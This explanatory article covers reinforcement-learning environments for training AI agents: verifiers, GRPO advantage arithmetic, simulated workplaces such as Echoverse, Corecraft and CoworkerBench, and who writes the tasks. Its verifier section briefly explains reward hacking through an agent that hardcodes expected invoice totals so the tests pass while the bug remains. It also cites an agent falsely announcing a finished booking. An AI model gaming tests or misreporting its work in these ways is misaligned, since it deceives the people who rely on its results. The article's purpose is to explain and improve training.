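# Reinforcement learning in simulated software, data science, finance and legal work

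## What an environment, a task and a verifier are, and how an agent learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to do more of what scored well. Researchers used the method on games and simulated robots long before they used it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024 AI developers have also used it to teach language models professional work. They turn the model into an agent by giving it tools for running commands, opening files or clicking buttons. The agent then practises in simulated workplaces, such as a code repository with a bug, a copy of a financial data terminal, a spreadsheet program loaded with raw sales figures, or a folder of contracts. An automatic check scores every attempt.

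### A repository with a bug

In an invented but typical example, a small Python library computes invoice totals. Its discount function rounds each line before adding the lines up, so some totals are off by a cent. The agent gets the source code in a folder and a one-sentence instruction to correct the totals.

The environment is the simulated setting the agent acts in, including its files, data and software, and the rules by which actions change them. For the invoice library, it consists of the repository at one saved version, an operating system with Python installed, and a command line. The agent's edits change the files, and the agent receives the output of any program it runs. Developers often pack the environment into a Docker container, a sealed bundle of files and software that starts in the same condition every time. The agent's workspace is the folder of files it starts with, together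 with any databases.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally models an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not see the whole state. In the invoice environment, the state is the entire content of the container, but the agent sees only what its commands have printed so far, so it cannot tell that the discount function rounds too early until it has opened the right file. An environment can connect to a training system through only a few calls. OpenEnv, an open-source interface for environments, needs three, according to its maintainers in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks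 with OpenEnv* (2026): "reset" starts an attempt, "step" submits an action and returns an observation and a reward, and "state" returns the current state.

A task is an instruction to reach a goal in an environment from a fixed starting state, paired with a verifier. The verifier is the procedure that scores an attempt and so supplies the reward. For the invoice library it runs a test suite. Some of the tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. The others pass on the original code and must go on passing, so that the agent cannot mend the discounts by breaking the tax calculation. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, write such a verifier as a product. Each check c looks at the final state e and returns 1 or 0, and

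V(e) = c₁(e) × c₂(e) × … × cₙ(e),

so one failed check out of forty brings the whole score to zero.

Harbor's *Overview* documents a common file format for such tasks. Each task is a folder that holds an instruction, an environment, a test script and a reference solution that the task's author knows to be correct. The script must write a number to a file, and Harbor uses that number as the reward. The agent sees neither the reference solution nor the tests. The reference solution is used to test the verifier. If the verifier rejects it, the task has a fault that someone must find before any agent trains on it.

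A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all the agent's actions and outputs. It is also called a trial, an episode or a trajectory. On the invoice task, the agent might list the files, read the discount function, run the tests, change two lines, run the tests again and announce that it has finished. The agent should get no credit for the announcement. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

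The harness is the program that connects the model to the environment. It gives the model its tools, manages the text the model has in view and runs its loop of actions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. The pass rate, the share of rollouts on a task that the verifier accepts, therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Engineers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi ran the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in seven harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects. According to their technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the average pass rate was 36.4% in one harness and 60.6% in another.

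There are three main kinds of verifier, and many tasks combine them. Tests run the agent's code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. Final-state checks inspect a file or database after the attempt, for instance to see whether a spreadsheet contains the right pivot table. Rubrics list separate criteria for a memo or report, and a language model judges whether the work meets each one.

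Any of these can be wrong. Suppose the agent leaves the rounding error in place and adds a few lines of code that return the expected totals only for the invoices in the test suite. Every test passes, but the bug is still there. This is a false positive, and an agent that earns its reward this way is reward hacking. In a false negative, the verifier rejects an attempt even though the agent did the task. Anthropic reports a borderline case in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

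### Datasets, benchmarks and loose terms

A dataset is a fixed list of examples. For the invoice bug, it would hold the complaint and the correct repair, and the model would learn to reproduce that repair but would never see the result of its own bad repair. Li and colleagues describe this as the difference between an open loop and a closed one. In an environment, which is a closed loop, each action changes the state that the agent has to deal with next. The distinction is less clear for simple tasks. A mathematics problem with an answer key needs no files or tools, so it has hardly any environment, but it still works as a reinforcement learning task because a verifier can compare the answer with the key.

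A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and it may not supply everything needed for training. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, set the pattern for testing agents on real repositories, but *R2E-Gym* (2025) lists the lack of executable training environments among SWE-bench's limitations. Prime Intellect, a startup that runs a public hub for environments, calls training environments and agent evaluations basically the same thing. They are the same as software, but they differ in whether the tasks have been kept out of training. A model's success on a task it has practised for hours reveals little about its ability.

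People use "environment" and "task" in different ways. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that some use "environment" for a single container with one task and others for a whole collection of containers. In older reinforcement learning, an environment also includes the reward and the range of starting states, and a task is one starting state. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one environment containing 2,438 tasks, each with its own codebase. In Harbor's format, each task has its own environment subfolder, so the same material would count as 2,438 environments. Prime Intellect has changed its definition more than once. The *Overview* for a now deprecated version of its software library defined an environment as a dataset, a harness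 and a reward function. The next version defined it as a set of tasks plus a harness, and later documentation defines it as the control flow between the agents that work on a task. A claim that a lab trained on ten thousand environments is therefore unclear unless the lab explains what it counted as an environment.

### One training step

To train on the invoice task, the developer runs it several times from the same starting state with the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. Suppose there are eight rollouts and the verifier accepts two. The training procedure must then use the eight scores to update the model.

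The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that. It takes the average score of the group as the expectation and gives each rollout an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s,

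where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation, that is, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. With two acceptances in eight, μ = 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, which gives s = √((2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each rejected one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

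| Accepted, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

The procedure then assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word) and shifts the model's parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable. Limits on the size of the shift keep the model from changing too much at once. The assignment is crude, because if an accepted rollout contained twenty minutes of pointless searching before the repair, the searching gets +1.73 too. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* notes that rewarding outcomes can reinforce faulty steps, and Xiaomi's engineers cancel the credit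 for malformed tool calls inside successful rollouts.

The same arithmetic makes scoring errors harmful. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the two good repairs, that rollout goes from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model learns to avoid something that worked. Errors can also come from outside the tests. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that when the rendering program timed out, the attempt scored zero, just as a bad painting would. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Paniego fixed this by leaving such attempts out of the group.

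Real runs use many more than eight rollouts. Each step of Xiaomi's training used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, and each rollout was between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long.

### Why builders want tasks of middling difficulty

When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to compare. The model learns nothing from the task at that step, though the eight attempts cost as much as any others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is the end of a continuous scale. Let k of G rollouts succeed, and write g₊ for the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the successful rollouts more probable, and g₋ for the same average over the failures. Weighting each rollout by its advantage and simplifying gives

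update = s × (g₊ − g₋), with s = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The standard deviation used to rescale the advantage also acts as a multiplier on the whole update. It is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all or none do. The proof covers only pass-or-fail rewards and does not account for the limits on step size.

The chance that the G rollouts in a group all pass or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the pass rate. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% and about 17% at a pass rate of 20%. *DRIFT* (2026) accordingly states that at least 83.2% of groups should yield a signal as long as the pass rate stays between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the share of groups without a signal rises quickly. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which the small model Llama-3.1-8B had recorded pass rates, and found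 that 44% of groups of eight would yield no signal. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17%. Workplace tasks will have a different spread of difficulty, but there is no reason to expect fewer groups without a signal.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed use rules of thumb that mostly fit this picture. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, all the rollouts fail 85% of the time in a group of eight but only 27% of the time in a group of 64, so the rule makes sense for a lab that can run large groups. One interviewee described a useful mix as some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the model becomes able to solve the hardest ones as it learns. Developers might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula does not explain that threshold, because at 70% a group of eight is unanimous only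 6% of the time and the multiplier is close to its maximum. The more likely reason is that the model has less left to learn from the task and would gain more from the same computing power on a harder one.

A pass rate of exactly zero is also a problem because the score alone doesn't show whether the task is hard or impossible. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task across many attempts, the task is usually broken. A typical fault is a test that looks for a script at a file path missing from the instruction. A reference solution that passes the verifier rules out some faults, but not this one, because its author knew the path.

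Developers handle unanimous groups in several ways. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples replacements, as do Xiaomi's engineers. This is wasteful when rollouts are long; in Xiaomi's larger run, rollouts used 43.8% of the compute. Dr. GRPO, another variant, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by s. In the example, this gives +0.75 and −0.25. It also makes the update proportional to s², so very easy and very hard tasks count for less. *MiMo-V2.6* uses this form on coding tasks. For some coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi's engineers also multiply the test result by a rubric score for quality, so even eight passing rollouts can receive different rewards.

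GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but other formulas can. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a constant, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. With groups of four, this method scored 73.8% on a test of school mathematics, against 28.4% for Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%, which suggests that the change matters mainly to people who can run only a few rollouts per task.

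### Three uses for the same material

Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning, but also for evaluation and for collecting examples for supervised fine-tuning. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. The same environment can be used for either with little change. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for example, describes how TRL, a library for training language models, reads Harbor task folders directly and takes the verifier's score as the reward.

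The desired pass rate is different for training and for customer use. A task that the agent passes half the time is close to ideal for training, but an agent that fails that often would be a poor product. Anthropic points out that even an agent with a 75% pass rate succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen examples. A developer runs a capable model on the tasks, keeps the rollouts that the verifier accepted and trains another model to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues tested six current models on 105 command-line tasks, and none passed half of them. They then fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on the successful parts of those runs, which improved its performance on two other benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning requires less from the environment than reinforcement learning does, because one good rollout is enough,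 whereas GRPO needs several with different scores. It therefore suits work where good attempts are easy to produce and a reliable verifier is hard to write. One startup founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that labs behind the frontier tend to favour fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Many developers use both methods, starting with imitation so that the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

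### From mathematics to office work

Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, applied GRPO to about 144,000 school and competition questions, with 64 attempts at each. It scored the attempts with a learned reward model, where later systems would use a verifier. OpenAI's o1, released that September after training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, started the wave that Barber and Denain describe. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, which they called the first environment for training software-engineering agents. Agents could now practice on whole repositories instead of single questions.

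Office and professional tasks followed from 2025. Barber and Denain's interviewees said these were a major area of growth, with examples such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and building spreadsheets and slides. Some thought that demand for mathematics tasks was already shrinking, partly because skill at mathematics carries over poorly to other work. However, in the training run behind *MiMo-V2.6*, from October 2026, coding still supplied 68% of the tasks, visual design 13% and general tool use 12%.

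## How a workplace is simulated

Copying a code repository takes one command, and the copy behaves just like the original. An office is harder to copy. Suppose a customer of an online shop wants a refund for a faulty graphics card. The clerk looks up the order, checks its date against the returns policy, and may have to ask a supervisor before issuing the refund in one program and updating the support ticket in another. To practise this job, an agent needs records that agree with one another and programs that respond as the real ones do. It may also need someone to play the customer and the supervisor.

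### Data, applications, interfaces, starting state and reset

The data have to be consistent. If the order record and the payment record give different purchase dates by accident, neither the agent nor the verifier can tell whether the customer is still entitled to a refund. *CoworkEnv* (2026), which describes a way to generate training environments for office agents, therefore requires records about the same customer to agree across services. Builders usually achieve this by generating the facts first and the documents afterwards. The pipeline in *WinSyn* (2026) expands a short seed document into a company, its employees, its projects and a log of each day's work. These hidden facts are the source of truth for everything the agent can read. *AutoBuddy* (2026) also uses the hidden facts to compute correct answers. In its example, three training runs finish at an AI lab, and the lab then rules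 that staff may compare only runs that used the same data. Code applies the rule to the three runs, and the agent has to reach the same conclusion from mail, chat and files.

Applications store the workplace's data and enforce the rules for changing it. A refund should update the order, the customer's balance and the ticket, and the program should block a second refund of the same order. The agent should be able to use a simulated application exactly as it would use the real one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes a simulated version of Zendesk, a help-desk program, that accepts the same paths and parameters as the original and returns the same pages of results.

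An agent can reach an application through three kinds of interface. Through a programming interface, it calls a named function, such as "process return", and gets structured text back. Through a command line, it types commands. Through a graphical interface, it looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. Some environments offer more than one, like the customer-support simulator at Uber AI Solutions that Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. An application may work through one interface but not another. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues report in *Echoverse* that their copy of a code-hosting site had the logic for an action but no button to trigger it, so an agent could have completed the action by calling a function but not by using a mouse.

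The starting state is everything that is true in the simulated workplace when the agent begins, including the contents of every database and folder, the agent's permissions and the date. The date matters because a 30-day returns window may be open on Monday and closed on Tuesday. A reset restores this state for every rollout. Without a reset, if the agent refunded a graphics card in the first of eight rollouts, the order would no longer qualify for a refund in the other seven.

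### Realism against reproducibility

Realism is how closely a simulation matches a real workplace, both in the material the agent works with and in the consequences of its actions. Reproducibility means that the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same results and score.

The live service is the most realistic environment and one of the least reproducible. Listings, dates and layouts change, as Pandya and colleagues point out, so two attempts at a task start under different conditions. Hosts slow down or block automated traffic long before it reaches the volume that training needs. Trainers can't read the site's database, so a second model has to guess from screenshots whether a booking went through. The agent may also make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as emailing a stranger or moving someone's money.

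A local copy solves these problems but loses some realism, though less than it may seem, because a builder can reproduce messy conditions as easily as a tidy database. Arora and colleagues deliberately include failing tools, missing data and ambiguous replies. These can be identical in every rollout, and they do no harm as long as the builder knows the right answer. Realism conflicts with repeatability mainly when things change by themselves, such as a redesigned web page, a price that moves during the day or a colleague who words each answer differently. Builders mostly leave these changes out. In Echoverse, for example, the date is fixed and no new data arrive.

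### Echoverse

Echoverse is a set of twelve simulated applications from Microsoft Research. Ten each imitate a type of product, including email, team chat, online banking, hospital billing and a lodging marketplace. The other two drill the agent on date pickers and nested search filters, which agents often mishandle. The lodging site, EchoStay, has about 3,700 listings from a public collection of Airbnb data. Email and banking have no comparable public source, so a pipeline generates their records.

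Pandya and colleagues treat an application's database as its state and the screen as only a view of it. Because they own the database, they can give each rollout its own copy, inspect it, and discard it afterwards. If the task is to book a flat for four guests, the verifier lists the differences between the database before and after the attempt and looks for the booking. A model judge makes the final comparison, using only the recorded change and the expected one.

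The copies lack some features of the originals. Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow in its tasks and each workflow leaves a trace that a verifier can check. A banking site without mortgages can therefore be deep if no task involves one, while a booking site that cannot record the number of guests is shallow even if it has many pages.

Researchers trained the same small model on shallow and deep imitations of the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face, then tested it on the live sites. The shallow versions had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep versions early actions affected what the agent could do later. On Allrecipes, success fell from 80% to 75% after shallow training and rose to 85% after deep training. On Hugging Face, it stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. Each site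 had only a few dozen test tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks. The evidence that deep training helps, from the larger gain on Hugging Face, is therefore stronger than the evidence that shallow training hurts.

In Echoverse, a rollout may fail through no fault of the agent, because the application is broken, the goal is impossible, or the verifier is checking the wrong thing. Before a model trains on the failures, a group of software agents checks whether the interface allows the goal, whether the records named in the task exist, and whether the verifier tested the right thing. If they find a fault, they repair it and run the task again, but the repair may not make the goal easier. If they find none, the failure shows something the model still has to learn. In unclear cases they prefer to repair, because withholding a task does less damage than training on one that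 teaches the wrong lesson.

The loop found faults in several places. On a discussion forum, repairing the pages and speeding up loading raised the number of tasks solved in one set of 37 from 0 to 36. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded. A repair raised that share to 99%. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests blocked many bookings. Fixing it let an agent complete 78% of those bookings, up from 48%.

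The guest control shows why realism is hard to define. According to Pandya and colleagues, a person might set the number of guests easily, while an agent may fail to operate the control and leave the default in place without noticing. The copy could therefore seem fine to people who inspect it and still teach agents something false, such as that setting the number of guests is useless. But real websites also have awkward controls, and a builder who simplifies every control an agent fails to operate removes practice the agent needs. Echoverse's date-picker application provides this practice, with 100 different pages to train on. It is reasonable to keep a difficult control if it works when operated correctly, because the difficulty is realistic, and to treat it as a bug if a correct action has no effect.

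A model trained on EchoStay after two rounds of the loop scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for one trained on the first version. Each model was tested on its own version's tasks, so the increase reflects both better training and a fairer test.

### Corecraft, a company built for its tasks

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of environment, in which the agent works in customer support at Corecraft Computers, Inc., a fictional online seller of PC parts. The environment comes from Surge AI, a company that produces training data. The agent works with 23 tools instead of clicking through screens, and it uses them through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to software. Some tools search orders or products, some change records (by processing a return, for example), and one checks whether the parts of a PC are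 compatible.

The tools draw on more than 2,500 entities of 14 types: customers, orders, products, PC builds, support tickets, service agreements, shipping records, compatibility rules, warranty policies, loyalty tiers, help articles, promotions, stock levels and company policies. The entities are linked, so answering one customer may require looking up the order, the product, its warranty and a current promotion. Each rollout gets its own copy of the whole company in a Docker container. If the agent processes a return, later searches in that rollout show it.

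The tasks range from looking up an order to long jobs in which the agent finds the incompatible part in a planned PC, recommends a replacement and works out the new price. Some require the agent to write an email to a customer, and others require it to apply a rule, for example to decide whether a product still qualifies for a refund. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. A typical criterion is that the answer identifies a power supply as too weak for the graphics card.

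Mehta and colleagues followed three design principles. First, every record and tool must serve varied and difficult tasks, so they did not add entities just to make the company bigger. Second, people who know the work write the tasks and the rubrics. Third, the tasks follow how professionals work, including the order of steps and the form of the answer.

They also put in the flaws of real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. Several leading models of early 2026 failed to handle one flaw in Corecraft, a search tool that returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, it received exactly ten, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the full list. The round number and the lack of orders from the first half of the month were signs that the list might be incomplete.

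Training on Corecraft also improved a model's results on other benchmarks, and Mehta and colleagues think Corecraft's design principles help explain this. The explanation is plausible, but they have not yet tested it by training on a version with simpler records or weaker rubrics.

### Gym-Anything and existing software

Echoverse and Corecraft required someone to write new software, whereas *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) installs existing programs. Its agents see the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, as an office worker would. The menus, file formats and error messages are those of the real programs, which removes one major source of accidental bugs.

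Each environment consists of a configuration file and three scripts. The first script installs the program, the second loads data and settings, and the third prepares the starting state for one task. For the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, the first might be a single installation command, and the second might download a sample spreadsheet. Tasks for the same program share the first two scripts. A builder can read the scripts and change a single line. Earlier builders often set up a machine by hand and saved a snapshot of it. Aggarwal and colleagues object that snapshots are hard to inspect or reuse in part, and that any change means repeating the manual work.

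Much professional software cannot be installed in this way. Aggarwal and colleagues started with a list of about 16,600 programs used in American occupations. About 3,400 of them were free, ran without an online account, had a graphical interface and needed no special hardware, and they built environments for 200 of these. When a program did not meet these criteria, they looked for the closest substitute in the same category, much as LibreOffice Calc could replace Excel. A licensed financial data terminal is ruled out by its price alone. For such products, a builder has to either use a similar real program or build an imitation of the original.

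A simulated workplace can be unrealistic even when it runs real software. The AI agents that wrote the scripts sometimes filled a program with placeholder data, left it on its setup screen or said it was ready without checking. So Aggarwal and colleagues had a second agent inspect screenshots and logs. They also used real material where they could, such as public medical scans for radiology software and published emails for mail programs.

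### The tidy folder

Suppose an agent has to report last year's sales by region, and its workspace contains one file, sales_by_region.csv. The agent can do the arithmetic without deciding which data to trust. In a real company, the folder might also hold a draft, the previous year's version and an export that counts returns differently. An agent trained only on folders where every file is relevant to the task doesn't need to learn to search for the right one.

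Tidy folders result naturally from writing a task first and then creating the files it needs. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier simulated companies for containing the systems and data that the tasks require, but not the history of past operations or employees' different views of the company. Its own company exists before any of its tasks, so a file that belongs to one task is clutter in another. What an agent can see depends on its role and the date.

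Another solution is to start with a real company. Scale AI's *RL Environments*, a product page, advertises an environment based on the records of a mobile game studio with 51 employees, covering 2023 to 2026 and ten software systems. Scale AI anonymised the records and then restored enough detail to keep them coherent. The page gives no evidence of how realistic the records remained, and few companies would hand over such records. In Corecraft, by contrast, every record has to serve some task. The data can still be messy, because a record needed for one task can mislead the agent in another.

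### Environments that run as code and environments that a model improvises

In all the environments described so far, ordinary code carries out the agent's actions. It takes less work to have a language model simulate the software. The model receives a description of the tools and the history of the rollout, and when the agent calls a tool such as "process return", the model writes a plausible reply. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that agents can train this way without anyone building the real environment. According to *CM2* (2026), the method became popular because maintaining real interfaces takes so much engineering work.

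Improvised replies are less reproducible. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) warns that the same call can get different answers in different rollouts. One agent might look up the graphics card's warranty and find it valid, while another finds it expired. If only the first agent goes on to succeed, GRPO credits its actions for a success that was due to luck. The paper proposes storing past calls and replies so that the simulating model can consult similar ones before it answers.

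A more basic problem is that the model may give the right reply and still lose track of what changed. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvSimBench* on 400 actions from 167 environments. They gave seven leading models the tool's code and the full state before each action, asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state, and compared the predictions with what the code did.

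| Changes the action causes | Actions tested | Resulting state exactly right, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The models often missed side effects. In the refund example, this would be like changing the order's status but not the stock level or the customer's balance. The reply can hide the error by being correct anyway, and the agent would then continue in a simulation that no longer matched the reply. For four of the models, when an action caused at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50–64% of cases.

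These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the test required an exact match even for values taken from the computer's clock, which no model could predict. A wrong timestamp may also not matter in an office task. But the test was easier in one way, because each prediction started from a correct state. In a long rollout, the model would have to work from its own earlier predictions, including any mistakes.

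Simulators written in code make different errors. They can do only what their author wrote, so a missing feature stays missing and a faulty guest control fails every time. Because these errors are repeatable, they are easier to find and repair. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated text environments, recommends code where someone can state the rules exactly and a language model where the behaviour is open-ended. It also reports that on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, agents trained with a model simulating the environment did better than agents trained in the real one. One possible reason is that the simulated replies were more consistent than those of the noisy real system.

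The two methods can be combined. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model studies recorded calls to a tool, both successful and failed, and writes a Python program that imitates it. The program then handles the agent's calls, for example by checking that a calendar exists before adding an event. The model may misunderstand the tool when it writes the program, but it doesn't have to interpret the tool again on every call, and others can inspect the code.

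### Colleagues and customers

People are the hardest part of a workplace to simulate well in code. A clerk may need a supervisor's approval, or an analyst may have to ask a colleague which sales figures include returns. If the simulation's builder puts the approval or the answer in the task's folder, the agent only has to find a document. It no longer has to decide whom to ask, when to ask or what to do while waiting.

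Builders therefore usually have a language model play the other person. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the common method is to give the model a role and a goal and tell it to avoid too much detail. More realistic versions take the opening message from a real conversation or add a trait such as impatience, but simulated users still tend to be too helpful. Li, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 384,000 real conversations to imitate users. When this model replaced GPT-4o as the user, the agents' success fell sharply.

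*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the training-data company Mercor, has the most elaborate simulated colleagues so far. An agent spends a working day in one of 60 occupations, with its own mailbox, calendar and files. The 100 tasks include 482 colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. In one task the agent schedules programmes for a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing.

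Letting simulated colleagues talk freely would make every simulated day different, so Barres et al. use ordinary code to decide when a colleague acts and a language model to decide what the colleague says. Colleagues act only when something the agent does reaches them or when a script triggers them. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, regardless of the computer's speed, so deadlines fall at the same point in every run. If a scripted event does not happen as written, the run doesn't count.

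OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, passed 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but 50% in all three. In two of its three days at the television station, it offered the slot too early. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. Barres and colleagues made the benchmark harder by keeping only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. Still, the gap between the two kinds of check suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from dealing with people.

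It is less clear how closely the simulated colleagues resemble real ones. Barres et al. replaced the model that played the colleagues with two others and found no significant change in the scores of three agents, so the scores do not seem to depend on which of these models is used. But all three models are language models, and the colleagues they simulate may be equally patient. Barres et al. acknowledge that real colleagues may be less patient and less cooperative.

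## Who specifies the tasks and the verifiers

To turn a simulated workplace into a training task, someone has to decide what the agent should do and how to tell whether it has done it. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a task from Halluminate, a startup that sells training environments for financial work. The agent must mark changes in a statement of work, the document that sets out what a contractor will deliver. It works from 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions without altering clauses that should stay the same.

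### Five decisions

Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed Halluminate's tasks. But specifying such a task takes several decisions, and in most of the industry different people make them.

| Decision | In the contract task | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which work to train on | Contracts in company acquisitions | Lab staff, sometimes at a supplier's suggestion |
| What the instruction says | Whether to mention that the terms have changed | Hired professionals |
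| What counts as done | Which edits must appear and which clauses must stay | Hired professionals, often with a model's help |
| What to hide from the agent | The finished contract and the criteria | Engineers at the supplier or the lab |
| Whether to accept the task | Whether the verifier's scores are good enough to train on | The supplier's reviewers, then lab staff |

The choice of work often starts with something a model does badly. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a magazine feature that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes the usual pattern. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a supplier to hire chemists. When they have written enough tasks, the lab pauses the project to see how the tasks affect the model. It may then ask for a different type of task, or for organic chemists only. Suppliers also influence the choice. Halluminate, for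 example, tests leading models on financial work and builds environments around their failures.

Benchmarks cover some occupations far more than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with 923 American occupations and finds that 208 of them have at least one task with five or more benchmark prompts. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of the 7 in law, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells the kind of data that would fill them. It counted only public benchmarks, so the labs' private training tasks may cover more occupations.

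*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that once a lab has chosen the work, software engineers build the environment, while bankers, doctors or lawyers on contract design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward. Many of these contractors used to work at the firms whose work the labs want to automate. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (Zeff, 2025) reports that labs hire them instead of signing expensive data contracts with the firms. A verifier can therefore apply an investment bank's standards as one former employee described them, without anyone at the bank having approved the description.

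Models help draft documents and criteria. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a developer that generates synthetic finance and law tasks, each with its own reward. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, doubts that a model can write reliable criteria for its own mistakes.

Software companies know best how their own products behave, and some now work with the labs. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with the shopping platform Shopify. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, but the terms are not public. Google has the advantage of owning Docs and Sheets as well as a lab. Kourabi and Patel point out that its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use these products.

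The person preparing a task may decide what to hide from the agent without realizing it. A coding agent can sometimes find the answer in future commits, the saved versions of a repository from after the bug was fixed, so whoever prepares the repository has to remove them. In the contract task, a signed final version left among the 160 files would also reveal the answer.

The verifier scores rollouts automatically, so people have to judge beforehand whether a task is fit to train on.

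### What 18 insiders reported

Barber and Denain interviewed their 18 insiders in early 2026, nine in calls and nine in writing. Four more people checked the findings but didn't add to them. Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. Barber and Denain cite Kourabi and Patel's figure of about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

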